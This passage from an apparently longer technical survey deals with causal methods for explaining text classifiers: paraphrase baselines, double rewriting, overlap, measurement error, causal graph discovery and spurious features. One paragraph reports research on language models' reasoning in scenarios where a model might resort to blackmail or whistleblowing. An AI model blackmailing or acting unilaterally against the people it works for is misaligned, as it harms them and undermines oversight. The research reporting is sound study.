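Yang and colleagues compare each edit with paraphrases that change about the same share of the text, because larger changes can reverse more decisions. When paraphrases changed 5% of a patient's message, a small Llama 3.1 model reversed its decision on home care in 6% of cases, compared with 14% when they changed 60%. Yang and colleagues used this comparison to re-examine a published finding that patients' gender and writing style influence language models' decisions. Only 5 of 120 tests were significant, all of them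 for adding expressive language such as exclamations. The comparison can detect strong effects. When the question was whether the patient was male, swapping the gender changed 87% of the small model's answers.

However, two edits can change about the same number of answers and still have different effects. Suppose a model approves half of 1,000 loan applications. Paraphrasing the applications reverses 140 decisions (14%), 70 in each direction, so the number of approvals stays the same. Changing the applicants from men to women reverses 150 decisions (15%), turning 110 approvals into refusals and 40 refusals into approvals, so the number of approvals falls by 70.

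Yang and colleagues recommend a signed analysis when there is reason to expect an effect in a particular direction. They asked the model Qwen3-32B whether short biographies described professors or nurses. A gender swap changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did. But changing the subject from a man to a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 on average. This shift was consistent but usually too small to change the answer. A paraphrase baseline is therefore most useful for unsigned measures, where accidental effects of wording cannot cancel out.

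Accidental effects that always go in the same direction remain even in a signed average. Gat and colleagues' theorem about rewritten texts assumes there are no such effects. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) try to remove them in *RATE* by rewriting each text twice. They study reward models, which score language models' answers during training, but the same calculation works for a classifier's output.

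GPT-4o tends to correct typing errors when it rewrites a text, even when told to change only one feature. Reber and colleagues chose a feature that should not matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel, and added typing errors only to reviews that do. GPT-4o rewrote one of these reviews to begin with "Great" instead of "It", then rewrote the result to begin with "It" again.

| Text | Starts with a vowel | Typing errors | Reward |
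|---|---|---|---|
| Original | yes | yes | −7.6 |
| First rewrite | no | no | −5.6 |
| Second rewrite | yes | no | −5.6 |

- Original minus first rewrite: −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0
- Second rewrite minus first rewrite: −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0

The usual comparison wrongly attributes the effect of the typing errors to the initial vowel. Comparing the two rewrites gives the right answer because neither has typing errors. Across the collection, as Reber and colleagues added more errors, the estimate from single rewriting became increasingly negative, while the estimate from double rewriting stayed near zero.

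Another test measured the effect of length on a sentiment classifier's output, which should be close to zero. As reviews were selected to make length correlate more strongly with positive sentiment, the observed difference in output between long and short reviews rose steeply. Single and double rewriting both gave estimates near zero, but the single-rewriting estimates drifted downwards while the double-rewriting estimates remained stable.

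The proof that double rewriting is right on average mainly assumes that the unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and that their effect adds to the effect of the feature. Changing formality can easily violate the first assumption. Suppose a language model adds 20 words whenever it makes an email formal and removes 20 whenever it makes one informal, and a classifier ignores formality but raises the probability of "urgent" by 0.002 for each word. An informal email of 100 words becomes a formal one of 120 words and then an informal one of 100 words. The classifier's probabilities for the two rewrites differ by 20 × 0.002 = 0.04, the same as for the original and the first rewrite, so the second rewrite doesn't correct the error.

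The additivity assumption matters because double rewriting compares two texts that are both in the language model's tidy prose. If politeness affects a classifier's output only in carelessly typed emails, the comparison will miss the effect.

Better instructions can sometimes keep a formal rewrite from being longer than the original. "Send me the invoice today, the tax office wants it" has ten words, and so does the more formal "Kindly send the invoice today; the tax office requires it". But many people would write "I would be grateful if you could send me the invoice today, as the tax office requires it", which has 18. Holding the length fixed therefore also selects a particular kind of formality.

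### One feature, many versions

Medical treatments raise the same problem. VanderWeele and Hernan (2011) discuss surgery by surgeons of unequal skill in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*. A patient has a single "effect of surgery" only if the choice of surgeon doesn't affect the outcome, a condition they call treatment variation irrelevance. Otherwise, one can treat each surgeon's operations as a separate treatment, or average over the surgeons whom patients would get. The average is the useful figure for a health authority comparing surgery with radiation, since the best surgeon cannot perform every operation.

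A text can also be polite in different ways. In an invented example, a company's classifier sorts customers' emails into "urgent" and "routine", and each polite email is polite in only one way.

| Way of being polite | Change in probability of "urgent" | Share of customers' polite emails | Share of a language model's rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding "please" | −0.02 | 50% | 10% |
| Thanking the reader | −0.10 | 30% | 20% |
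| Turning the demand into a question | −0.25 | 20% | 70% |

The average effect is −0.09 with the customers' mix of versions and −0.20 with the language model's. Each average is correct for its own mix, so producing more rewrites would not move the second figure towards the first. To get the customers' average, an analyst would have to weight the rewrites to match how often each version occurs among customers. Even this assumes that rude customers, if they were polite, would choose the versions in the same proportions as customers who are already polite.

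A feature can also seem to have different effects in different groups of texts because each group contains a different version of it. Lundberg (2019), in *Versions of Treatment*, warns sociologists that treatments that seem to work differently in different groups may be different treatments. If politeness appears to matter more in emails to banks than in emails to shops, the classifier may be treating both the same way while customers express politeness differently, by writing "please" to shops and asking banks questions.

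Lundberg's slides contrast two views of how to handle multiple versions of a treatment. The epidemiologist Miguel Hernan recommends specifying the treatment "until no meaningful vagueness remains". For example, "Does drinking water kill?" becomes a question about drinking from one London pump rather than others during the cholera outbreak of 1854. The opposing view, which Lundberg takes from Pearl, is that a correct causal graph already defines every effect, so a vague effect is a sign that the graph lacks detail.

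For text, both views lead to more detailed features, such as "thanks the reader" in place of "polite". The most detailed feature is the exact wording, which removes all vagueness but limits the answer to one phrase. An analyst who wants to say something about politeness in general has to stop at a less detailed feature and specify the mix of versions of politeness they mean. The analyst has to make that choice however good language models become, because it is part of the question being asked.

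### Combinations that do not occur

Lack of overlap made it impossible to study a feminine "puente", and it also affects comparisons between existing texts. Here are 400 invented emails, with the classifier's average probability of "urgent" in each group.

| Length | Formal emails | Average | Informal emails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 180 | 0.5 | 20 | 0.4 |
| Short | 0 | unknown | 200 | 0.2 |

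The classifier's predictions for formal and informal emails differ by 0.28 on average, mostly because formal emails are long. Back-door adjustment for length would average the effect of formality in long emails, which is 0.1, with its effect in short ones. But there are no short formal emails, so the classifier's average prediction for them could be anything from 0 to 1, and the overall effect could be anything from −0.05 to 0.45. A regression that assumes formality has the same effect at every length would give 0.1, but the figure for short emails would come entirely from that assumption.

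The simplest fix is to limit the claim to a specified population. For emails that are formal, the effect is 0.1. Estimating it requires no short formal emails, but it does require the 20 long informal ones, each of which stands in for nine formal emails. If those 20 are unusual, they will skew the estimate.

Holding more features fixed makes overlap harder to achieve, and holding the whole text fixed makes it impossible, because the text determines whether it is polite. Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, propose a way to discard the part of the text that causes this failure. They used it to study whether polite complaints to a US consumer protection agency are more likely to get a response within 15 days.

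1. Train a language model to make two predictions for every complaint, one of the chance of a timely response if the complaint is polite and one if it is not. Each prediction is learned only from complaints of that kind.
2. Represent each complaint by these two numbers alone. Phrases that reveal politeness but don't help to predict the response drop out.
3. Estimate from the two numbers how probable it is that the complaint is polite. This probability can now lie between 0 and 1.
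4. Use these probabilities as weights to compare polite complaints with impolite ones that are otherwise similar.

Without adjustment, polite complaints were 3.8 percentage points less likely to get a timely response. After the adjustment, the estimate was that politeness raised the chance by 20 points. Nobody knows the true effect for these complaints. In simulations where the true effect was known, the method's 95% confidence intervals contained it in only 57% to 87% of runs, so they were too narrow. A simpler method's intervals almost never contained it. When the outcome is a classifier's prediction, running the classifier gives one of the two numbers in step 1 exactly, but the other is still an estimate.

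Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, make the choice of population part of the definition. They divide a text into the feature of interest and everything else, and define the isolated effect as

E[Y(1, rest) − Y(0, rest)], with the rest drawn from a distribution P*

Y is the outcome, which in their work is usually a reader's response but could be a classifier's output. P* must be the same for texts with and without the feature. It could be the rest of all the emails, or the rest of the formal ones only, and the effect can differ between the two. Lin and colleagues contrast the isolated effect with a "natural" effect, which includes whatever usually accompanies the feature. (This is a different use of the word from Pearl's natural direct effect.)

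Since no one can record everything else in a text, they also derive a limit on the bias from what the record omits:

|bias| ≤ σ × ν × C_Y × C_D

Here σ measures how badly the recorded information predicts the outcome, and ν grows when a few texts carry very large weights. The two C's are the analyst's assumptions about how much the omitted information would add to the prediction of the outcome and to the weights. Recording more information usually lowers σ but raises ν, because fewer texts match on everything recorded. In the email example, the 20 long informal emails account for 90% of ν².

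On product reviews with simulated outcomes, the estimates approached the true effects as the number of recorded word categories rose from two to nine. The method was much less precise on Reddit posts about two weight-loss drugs, where the true difference was known from a clinical trial. Every interval for the isolated effect contained both the true value and zero.

More data or a better record can help if a combination of features is rare. But some combinations don't occur at all, such as a toaster review that praises the acting. The analyst then has to restrict the question, for example to reviews of products with actors.

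### Texts unlike the training data

Overlap seems to be less of a problem for edited texts, because an editor can write the short formal emails that customers never send. But the classifier wasn't trained on anything like these emails, so its output depends on how it happens to generalize to them.

Deleting words can also create unfamiliar inputs. Feder and colleagues deleted adjectives to get their reference effects and acknowledge that this may sometimes have made sentences ungrammatical. "It's a lovely table" becomes "It's a table", which is grammatical, but "The film is dull" becomes "The film is". If a classifier ignores adjectives but gives ungrammatical text a probability of 0.5, deleting the adjectives could move a review from 0.1 to 0.5. The adjectives would then seem to have an effect of 0.4, although the classifier responded only to the broken grammar. Deleting the same number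 of other words would reveal the problem, because the prediction would move just as far.

Unnatural edits can also make an effect look too small. *Thought Branches* (2025) reports this for the reasoning that language models write before they act, in scenarios where a model might resort to blackmail or whistleblowing. Inserting handwritten sentences into the reasoning hardly changed how often the models did so, and the models often ignored or quickly overwrote them. Replacing a sentence with one that the model itself produced at the same point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the behaviour. The finding applies only partly to classifiers, which don't go on writing after an edit, but an edit that reads oddly in its context could also have too little effect on a classifier.

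One argument for using unnatural texts is that they can distinguish between classifiers that ordinary texts cannot. Imagine that every formal email a company receives is long and every informal one is short. A classifier that looks only at formality and another that looks only at length could then give identical predictions for all of these emails. A short formal email would tell the two classifiers apart. The result would matter if the company expected new customers who write such emails, or if someone might write them deliberately to get attention. It would not help to predict what either classifier will do with ordinary emails.

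More natural edits are therefore useful, and language models have made them much easier to produce. Even a fluent rewrite can be a kind of email that customers never send, and whether such an unusual text is a fair test depends on where the classifier will be used.

### Errors in measuring the feature

Matching, adjustment and weighting all require knowing which texts have the feature. Labeling thousands of emails as polite or impolite by hand is slow, so researchers often use a second classifier. Wood-Doughty, Shpitser and Dredze (2018), in *Challenges of Using Text Classifiers for Causal Inference*, studied how such a classifier's mistakes change an estimated effect.

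This example uses the probabilities from one of their simulations. In a collection of emails, 40% are complaints. Of the complaints, 10% are polite, compared with 40% of the other emails. The main classifier labels an email urgent with probability 0.5, plus 0.2 if it is a complaint and 0.1 if it is polite, so the true effect of politeness is 0.10. The second classifier mislabels a random 10% of the polite emails and a random 10% of the impolite ones.

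| Per 1,000 emails | Labelled polite | Truly polite among these | Labelled impolite | Truly polite among these | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 180 | 50% | 820 | 1% | 0.049 |
| Other emails | 420 | 86% | 580 | 7% | 0.079 |

Averaging the two estimates with weights of 0.4 and 0.6 gives 0.067, a third less than the true effect, even though the second classifier is 90% accurate. The error is largest for complaints, because few of them are polite and half of those labelled polite are mislabelled. An analyst comparing features could wrongly conclude that a rare feature matters less than a common one.

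If both error rates are known, a correction is possible:

true share = (measured share − false-positive rate) / (1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate)

For complaints, this gives (0.18 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.10, the true value. Applying the correction separately to the emails that the main classifier calls urgent and those it calls routine recovers the true effect. But the division can magnify small errors. If both rates are 45%, the divisor is 0.1, so an error of one percentage point in the measured share becomes one of ten points.

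In Wood-Doughty and colleagues' experiments, the corrected estimates varied enormously. On the simulated data, leaving out the correction worked better, probably because their text classifier was almost perfect. They may also have used the wrong error rate in the correction. The formula requires the share of truly polite emails that are mislabelled, but the paper defines the rate as the share of emails with a given label that are mislabelled. With that definition, the formula would give 45% instead of 40% for the share of polite emails among non-complaints. If their code followed the printed definition, the correction could not have worked properly.

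Random mistakes shrink an effect in this example, but mistakes that the two classifiers share can create the appearance of one. Suppose half of all emails are polite, and a fifth of both the polite and the impolite ones contain a smiley. The main classifier ignores politeness but lowers the probability of "urgent" by 0.3 when an email contains a smiley. The second classifier labels every email with a smiley as polite and is otherwise always right. A third of the emails it labels polite then contain a smiley, and none of the others do. Politeness therefore appears to have an effect of −0.10, although its true effect is zero. This is a risk when both classifiers are built on the same language model.

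Better classifiers and a sample of emails labelled by hand can reduce all of these errors, as long as each email has a correct label. Gui and Veitch assume that readers always perceive the politeness the writer intended. If a third of readers find an email polite and the rest find it cold, the second classifier's error rate is undefined until someone decides whose judgment defines the feature.

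## Where the graph and the list of features come from

After deciding whose judgment defines politeness, an analyst still has to decide which other features belong in the model and which features affect which others. In most studies, the researchers make these decisions themselves. Gat and colleagues say that the graph, which any causal estimate requires first, describes "our causal beliefs". Their graph for restaurant reviews leaves open whether the text affects the star rating or the rating affects the text. LIBERTy's graphs are also hand-drawn, but they are correct by construction because the texts were generated from them.

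### What a different arrow changes

The restaurant graph has no arrow between noise and ambiance, although a loud room could easily spoil the atmosphere. Suppose one does affect the other, and improving the first also improves the second in half of the reviews. If the effects are additive, changing each aspect from negative to positive has the following total effects on BERT's rating, in stars. The first row repeats the estimates from CEBaB's human edits.

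| Arrow in the graph | Noise | Ambiance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 1.27 |
| From noise to ambiance | 1.39 | 1.27 |
| From ambiance to noise | 0.75 | 1.65 |

Noise matters less than ambiance under the first graph and more under the second. Under the third, ambiance also overtakes service, which has an effect of 1.42. The classifier and the edits are the same in all three cases.

A missing confounder can reverse the sign of an estimate. Suppose a quiet room raises a classifier's probability of "positive" by 0.05 and a remark about good value raises it by 0.20. Cheap restaurants tend to be loud, so 60% of reviews of loud restaurants praise the value, compared with 20% of reviews of quiet ones. An analyst who leaves price out of the graph and matches reviews only on food, service and ambiance will estimate the effect of quiet as 0.05 + 0.20 × (0.2 − 0.6) = −0.03.

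### Graphs that fit the same data

Data often cannot show which graph is right. If noise and ambiance are correlated, an arrow in either direction would explain the correlation, and so would a hidden common cause.

Recording a third feature does not always help. Suppose that annotators record the slant of each news article instead of the outlet's leaning, and that the counts are the same as in the earlier table of 800 articles. Among articles with the same slant, the politician's name and the harshness of the adjectives are then unrelated. Three graphs imply this pattern:

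- slant → name and slant → adjectives
- name → slant → adjectives
- adjectives → slant → name

Under the second graph, naming the politician changes the slant and therefore the adjectives, so the total effect is 0.46. Under the other two, it is 0.10. Collecting more articles would not help us choose between the graphs, because all three are Markov equivalent, meaning that they fit the data equally well.

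A collider leaves a different pattern, because its causes can be unrelated overall and become related only when the collider is held fixed. Causal discovery algorithms search for this pattern and use it to work out the direction of other arrows.

### Global Causal Analysis

Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, proposed learning a graph over a classifier's predictions and a set of features that people can interpret. They tried it on photographs of birds and chest X-rays, using an existing algorithm called FCI:

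1. Link every pair of variables.
2. Remove a link if the two variables are independent, either overall or among cases with the same values of some other variables.
3. Find the colliders, and use them to add arrowheads to the remaining links.

The only restriction imposed in advance is that the prediction cannot affect a feature. In the finished graph, an arrow from a feature to the prediction means the feature is a cause of the prediction. A double-headed arrow between them means they share a hidden cause and the feature does not affect the prediction. A circle at one end of a link means the data do not determine whether that end has an arrowhead.

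For example, suppose that some internet forums use more emojis than others, and that the forum is unrelated to a classifier's predictions. If forum and prediction are related among comments with emojis, emoji use must be a collider, meaning that its links with forum and prediction both have arrowheads pointing to it. The prediction cannot affect the comment, so something unrecorded must affect both emoji use and the prediction.

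The reasoning depends on faithfulness, the assumption that variables are independent only because the graph has no open path between them, never because two effects cancel out. In the hiring classifier, the direct and indirect effects of gender cancelled out, which violates this assumption, so step 2 could remove the link between gender and score. Sani and colleagues also assume that no feature's value completely determines another's.

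In *Explaining Model Behavior with Global Causal Analysis* (2023), Robeer, Bex and colleagues applied the method to text. They fine-tuned DistilRoBERTa, a small language model, to classify Reddit comments as positive, negative, ambiguous or neutral. The model classified 73.1% of the test comments correctly. They then ran FCI on its predictions for 5,027 comments and 24 features, 23 of which software can compute. These include counts of words associated with joy or disgust, the average positivity of the words ("valence"), text length, and mentions of names or gendered words.

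A graph for the "positive" class used 13 of the features and had arrows to the prediction from joy words and valence. Emojis had only a double-headed arrow. In the graph for all 24 features and all four classes, the causes were the number of sentences, arousal and dominance. The last two, like valence, are scores for emotional tone. Valence itself had a double-headed arrow in this graph.

The two results for valence contradict each other. If changing a comment's valence affects whether the classifier labels it positive, it also affects which of the four classes the classifier assigns. At least one of the two graphs must therefore be wrong about valence.

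The stability test could not have detected this problem because its score compares only which pairs of variables are linked, not the arrowheads on the links. Robeer and colleagues relearned each graph from random subsamples containing 80% of the comments and report an average agreement score of 0.988 out of 1. For the largest graph, which has 300 possible links, a score of 0.98 means about six links differed.

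To test how much of the classifier's behaviour the features could account for, Robeer and colleagues also trained a second model to predict the classifier's output from them. The second model's F1 score was 42.0 for the four classes together, 59.8 for "positive" and 3.5 for "ambiguous". They consider the first two scores very informative, but the list of features still seems to omit much of what the classifier responds to, and anything it omits can act as a hidden common cause.

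Two other aspects of the study make the graphs less reliable. First, the reading-grade score is calculated from the syllable, word and sentence counts, which casts doubt on the assumption that no feature determines another. FCI could not find the direction of any link among the length features and the reading grade. Second, a missing link is weak evidence of no effect, because the independence tests divide the comments into small groups. Three features with ten values each, for example, would divide the 5,027 comments into 1,000 groups of about five.

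Some of the arrows would be easy to check. If the number of sentences affects the prediction, joining two sentences with a semicolon should sometimes change it. Robeer and colleagues leave such interventions to future work.

### Chains of counterfactual texts

Learning a graph from real texts is harder because they contain few examples of unusual combinations of features. *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write the missing examples. It also changes what the graph represents. The order is text → features → prediction, where the features are properties that the model being explained detects in the text, and the arrows are meant to describe that model's reasoning.

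One language model does nearly all the work:

1. It classifies each text, and its answers replace the true labels.
2. It proposes features that distinguish the classes. For each text, it then lists the classes that each feature supports. A headache might support both migraine and sinusitis, for example. The method keeps up to five features that often support some classes but not others.
3. It rewrites each text in a chain of 11 rounds. In each round it takes the features in turn and tries to make each one support a randomly chosen class more or less than before.
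4. A causal discovery algorithm called σ-CG learns a graph from all the accepted texts. It allows features to affect one another in a loop, and the researchers require every link with the prediction to point towards it.

For instance, the model might change "I feel a strong headache that gets worse in the light" to "I feel a strong headache since this morning", which removes the light sensitivity. It then annotates the new text. The method accepts a rewrite if the intended feature changed as requested and at most one or two others changed. Otherwise the model gets feedback and up to five more attempts. Each accepted text is the starting point for the next change, so with five features one original can produce up to 55 new texts.

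Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues applied the method to Gemini 2 Flash, Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B. The tasks were diagnosing diseases from LIBERTy's posts, classifying film reviews and choosing the better of two answers to a question. For the last task they learned a separate graph for each question, because the criteria for good travel advice have little in common with those for good programming advice.

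Nobody knows the correct graph of a language model's reasoning, so the graph was tested by checking whether each variable's direct causes were good predictors of it. These causes were compared with every set of features that left out at least one of them. The direct causes did better than the average of the other sets for all three models and all three tasks. They predicted 67% of Gemini's diagnoses correctly, compared with an average of 61% for the other sets. For its film reviews, the figures were 80% and 77%.

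This test gives little evidence about the direction of an arrow, because an effect can predict its cause as well as the cause predicts the effect. It also favours graphs with many arrows. If all five features have arrows to the prediction, every alternative set contains fewer features and will usually predict worse. The graph requires all of the text's influence to pass through the features, but their values failed to predict about a third of the diagnoses. The simple regression used in the test may explain part of this failure.

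As the chains of rewrites grew longer, the graphs for Gemini and Qwen eventually stopped changing, but a few links in the GPT-OSS graph kept changing. A stable graph can still be wrong, because the later rewrites come from the same model as the earlier ones and share its tendencies.

The arrows could describe the world, how the model writes text, or how it classifies text. The disease posts help to rule out the first. All three models listed fever, facial pressure, nasal congestion and light sensitivity, and two also listed fatigue. In the equations that generated the posts, the only arrows between symptoms lead to headache, which none of the models listed. Any arrow between the listed symptoms must therefore have another source. The graphs also differed between models, even though the posts were the same.

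It is harder to separate how the model writes from how it classifies. If a model tends to add fatigue whenever it adds fever, the accepted texts will link the two symptoms, and the graph may show an arrow between them even if the model treats them separately when diagnosing. The limit on side effects also shapes the data by excluding rewrites in which one change has many consequences.

The arrows to the prediction have a similar problem. In Global Causal Analysis, the prediction cannot affect the length of a comment. Here, the features are the model's judgments about which diagnosis each symptom supports. A model that has already diagnosed influenza may classify the patient's tiredness as supporting influenza because of that diagnosis. The influence would then run from the diagnosis to the feature, but under the rule in step 4, the arrow would point the other way.

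Using one model to annotate the texts and another to rewrite them would help show which arrows depend on the rewriting model. Each rewrite in a chain has a known target, so comparing the classifier's predictions before and after the change would give better evidence than the method appears to use. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues instead pool the texts and look for patterns of independence among them.

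### Finding the features with UNMASK

Both methods can go wrong if the list of features is incomplete. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) concentrate on the list and do not try to learn the arrows between features. They look for surface patterns that a classifier uses as shortcuts, and express each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. One such line checks whether a sentence contains "never", "no", "not" or a similar word.

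GPT-4o proposes the patterns after reading batches of 40 examples without their labels. Software removes duplicates, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that each rule matches its description. The statistical stage tests whether each pattern is associated with a class, corrects for the number of tests, and repeats the test on a held-out 30% of the examples. A pattern must raise the odds of the class by at least 50% in both parts of the data. The procedure keeps the ten patterns with the best combination of strength, frequency and precision.

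For each of these patterns, GPT-4o edits texts to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. Applying the rule to the edited texts confirms that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B judges the label without being shown the correct one. The classifier counts as relying on the pattern if the edits lower its probability for the associated class by more than 3 percentage points on average and the drop is statistically significant.

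Ravuru and Srivastava used 5,000 examples from each of two datasets, MNLI (natural language inference) and CivilComments (online comments labelled as toxic or not).

| Patterns remaining | MNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 625 | 1,695 |
| After removing duplicates | 395 | 506 |
| With a correct rule | 301 | 418 |
| After merging similar rules | 172 | 223 |
| Selected after the statistical tests | 10 | 10 |
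| BERT depends on them | 9 | 10 |
| RoBERTa depends on them | 6 | 10 |

The table below lists five of the ten MNLI patterns. The odds ratio measures how strongly a pattern is associated with its class in the data, and the last column shows which classifiers passed the test of dependence.

| Pattern | Associated class | Odds ratio | Change in probability after removal (points) | Dependent classifiers |
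|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | both |
| Negation in the hypothesis | contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | both |
| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | neither |

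Ravuru and Srivastava take the last row as evidence that a strong association in the data does not guarantee that a classifier uses the pattern. The principle is right, but this row is poor evidence for it. The estimated change is about the same as for negation, which passed the test, but the test had only 27 pairs of texts for the last pattern and 421 for negation. With 27 pairs, it would detect an effect of that size only about a third of the time.

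The patterns also overlap. Every text that matches the fourth or fifth rule also matches the negation rule, and the edits usually remove all the patterns in a text at once. In one example, a single edit to a pair of sentences about temples in Nepal removed four patterns. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that the measured change is therefore an upper limit on what each pattern contributes. Removing shared words can also require rewriting much of a sentence, and they did not compare such edits with equally large paraphrases that keep the pattern.

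A human reviewer found that 94 of 100 accepted edits kept the correct label and 98 removed the pattern. The method also gave a sensible result on film reviews, where the statistical stage selected lists of words such as "excellent" and "terrible". Rewording the reviews to remove these words but keep the sentiment hardly changed BERT's predictions, and none of the 13 tested lists passed.

The last step is to repair the classifier. One method retrains only its final layer, on examples chosen so that each pattern occurs equally often with every class. On CivilComments, Ravuru and Srivastava measured accuracy separately for toxic and harmless comments about each of eight demographic groups. BERT's accuracy on the worst of these 16 combinations rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, compared with 70.1% in earlier work that relied on people to label the groups. BERT's average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%.

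On natural language inference, a different repair worked best. It trains the classifier alongside a small model that receives only the patterns, so the classifier focuses on what the patterns cannot predict. On HANS, a test set built to detect classifiers that rely on words shared between the two sentences, this raised BERT's accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0% and RoBERTa's from 74.5% to 78.6%. Guessing would give 50%.

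The gains show that the patterns are useful, but they add little support for the causal test. On CivilComments, one pattern failed a stricter test in which the edit removed only that pattern. Leaving it out of the repair raised worst-group accuracy from 70.7% to 71.8%, a difference within the variation between training runs.

Automatic methods can also find only some kinds of features. Ravuru and Srivastava point out that their rules cannot capture topic, style or meaning. The CivilComments patterns covered six of the eight demographic groups but missed men and women. An analyst who wants to know how a classifier treats politeness, or the politician an article is about, still has to think of the feature first.

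### Intervening without a graph

A wrong graph may seem to matter less when one can edit the text and rerun the classifier. Sani and colleagues note that simulated interventions may be more informative than the observational data they use.

This reply is correct under any graph if an edit changes only the feature, which is often hard to achieve. In the example of the loud restaurants, changing "loud" to "quiet" in a review leaves the remark about good value unchanged, so the analyst gets the correct estimate of 0.05 even without having thought of price.

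For total effects, however, the edit has to include whatever else would have changed. In the example of noise and ambiance, the classifier responds to the same edits in the same way under all three graphs. Testing the classifier shows what happens to the prediction when a review describes a quieter room, a better atmosphere or both, but not how often a quieter room would have led the diner to praise the atmosphere.

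If a language model is told to change whatever the noise would have affected, its changes will reflect its assumptions about restaurants. Better evidence would come from the people who write the texts. An editor could assign subjects to journalists at random and compare the adjectives they use, and a researcher could compare reviews of the same restaurants before and after they install soundproofing.

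## When relying on a feature is an error

Even a correct estimate of a feature's effect on the prediction shows only that the classifier relies on the feature. Whether it should rely on the feature depends on how the feature relates to the true label. Swapping the title in "Titanic is a good film" for another leaves the reviewer's verdict unchanged, so a classifier whose prediction changes has made a mistake, because the title has too large an effect. Changing "good" to "not good" reverses the verdict, so the effect is too small if the classifier keeps the same prediction.

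Researchers call a feature spurious if it predicts the label in the training data but a classifier should not rely on it. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, point out that "should not" has no meaning in standard statistical learning, because training rewards the use of anything predictive. They propose a causal definition, in which an association is spurious if it comes from a common cause and not from a causal path between the feature and the label.

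### Irrelevant words and necessary words

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, object that the literature uses "spurious" for two different kinds of feature. The word "Titanic" may correlate with positive reviews because, for example, search engines return favourable reviews of famous films, but it has no effect on the label. The word "not" also correlates with certain labels, partly because of how people write examples, but it does affect the label. Even a human reader has to take it into account, although it isn't enough to determine the label alone.

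They separate the two with a pair of probabilities from Pearl's work on causation.

- The probability of necessity covers texts that contain the word and have label y. It is the probability that the label would no longer be y if a different word stood there.
- The probability of sufficiency covers texts that lack the word and have some other label. It is the probability that the label would become y if the word were there.

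The word "Titanic" has probabilities of necessity and sufficiency of about zero for a positive review, with exceptions such as a review that calls another film as good as *Titanic*. In natural language inference, "not" has a high probability of necessity for the label "contradiction". For example, "The difference will not grow" contradicts a premise that says a difference adds up over time, and removing "not" removes the contradiction. But "not" isn't sufficient for that label, because adding it to a hypothesis unrelated to the premise leaves the hypothesis unrelated.

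To estimate necessity, Joshi and colleagues had a language model replace the feature in 20 examples, then relabelled the edited examples themselves. Their estimates were 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for words shared between premise and hypothesis, and 0 for punctuation. These figures are rough and depend on which replacements the language model generates, since replacing "not" with "never" would preserve a contradiction. There are no matching estimates of sufficiency.

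If the distinction holds, making a model ignore a feature should be harmless when the feature is irrelevant and harmful when it is necessary. The experiments used RoBERTa and the inference dataset MNLI. The irrelevant feature was "!!", which the researchers added to a quarter of the examples, 90% of which were labeled "neutral". The necessary feature was word overlap.

In one experiment, a model was trained only on pairs with high overlap, with the labels balanced. It then did poorly on pairs with low overlap, especially when the correct answer was entailment. Training only on examples with "!!" and testing on examples without it made little difference. Balancing the data had removed the correlation between the feature and the label in both cases, but pairs with low overlap also require different knowledge, such as that northern Canada is cold.

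Another experiment used iterative nullspace projection to erase each feature from the model's vectors. Once a probe could no longer easily detect word overlap, accuracy fell sharply on non-entailment pairs that share many words. Erasing "!!" did not cause such a drop.

These results fit the prediction, but the two features differ in more than their relevance. The researchers inserted "!!", so it is unrelated to the rest of the sentence, whereas a real irrelevant feature such as a film title is associated with particular actors, plots and genres. Erasing a title could therefore do damage too, as Kumar and colleagues' work on projection suggests.

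A test on sequences of ten numbers avoids this problem because both features are artificial. In the first task, the label is 1 if the first two numbers are identical, and the presence of a 2 is irrelevant. In the second, the presence of a 2 reverses the label. As the correlation between the 2 and the label weakened, the 2 became harder to detect in the network's vectors in the first task but remained easy to detect in the second. A probe that still finds a feature after debiasing is therefore not evidence that the debiasing failed.

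The second task also exposes a flaw in the definitions. Adding a 2 to a sequence without one always reverses the label, so by the formula the 2 is fully sufficient for both labels. Joshi and colleagues define a feature's spuriousness as one minus its sufficiency, which makes the 2 not spurious at all. They describe sufficiency in words as producing the label in any context, but the formula leaves out contexts that already have the label.

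Necessary features are also harder to test. To test reliance on a title, one can swap the title and check that the prediction stays the same. Changing "not" should change the prediction, so the test has to keep the word and vary its context, which can make the examples harder for other reasons. For example, among non-entailed sentence pairs with high word overlap, RoBERTa correctly rejected entailment for 93.6% in MNLI but only 56.2% in the challenge set HANS, whose sentences use constructions that are rare in MNLI. The lower accuracy on HANS may be due to unfamiliar grammar as much as to reliance on shared words.

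### Whether a single word should predict the label

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, take a much stricter view. They argue that in a task that requires understanding language, no single word should carry information about the label. With two classes, this means

P(label = y | the text contains the word) = 0.5

for every word, including "amazing" in film reviews. A competent reader knows that "amazing" can appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence and would not decide on the word alone. On this view, the correlation between "amazing" and praise reflects how often people use the word in certain ways, and a dataset that contains the correlation lets a model score well without understanding the review.

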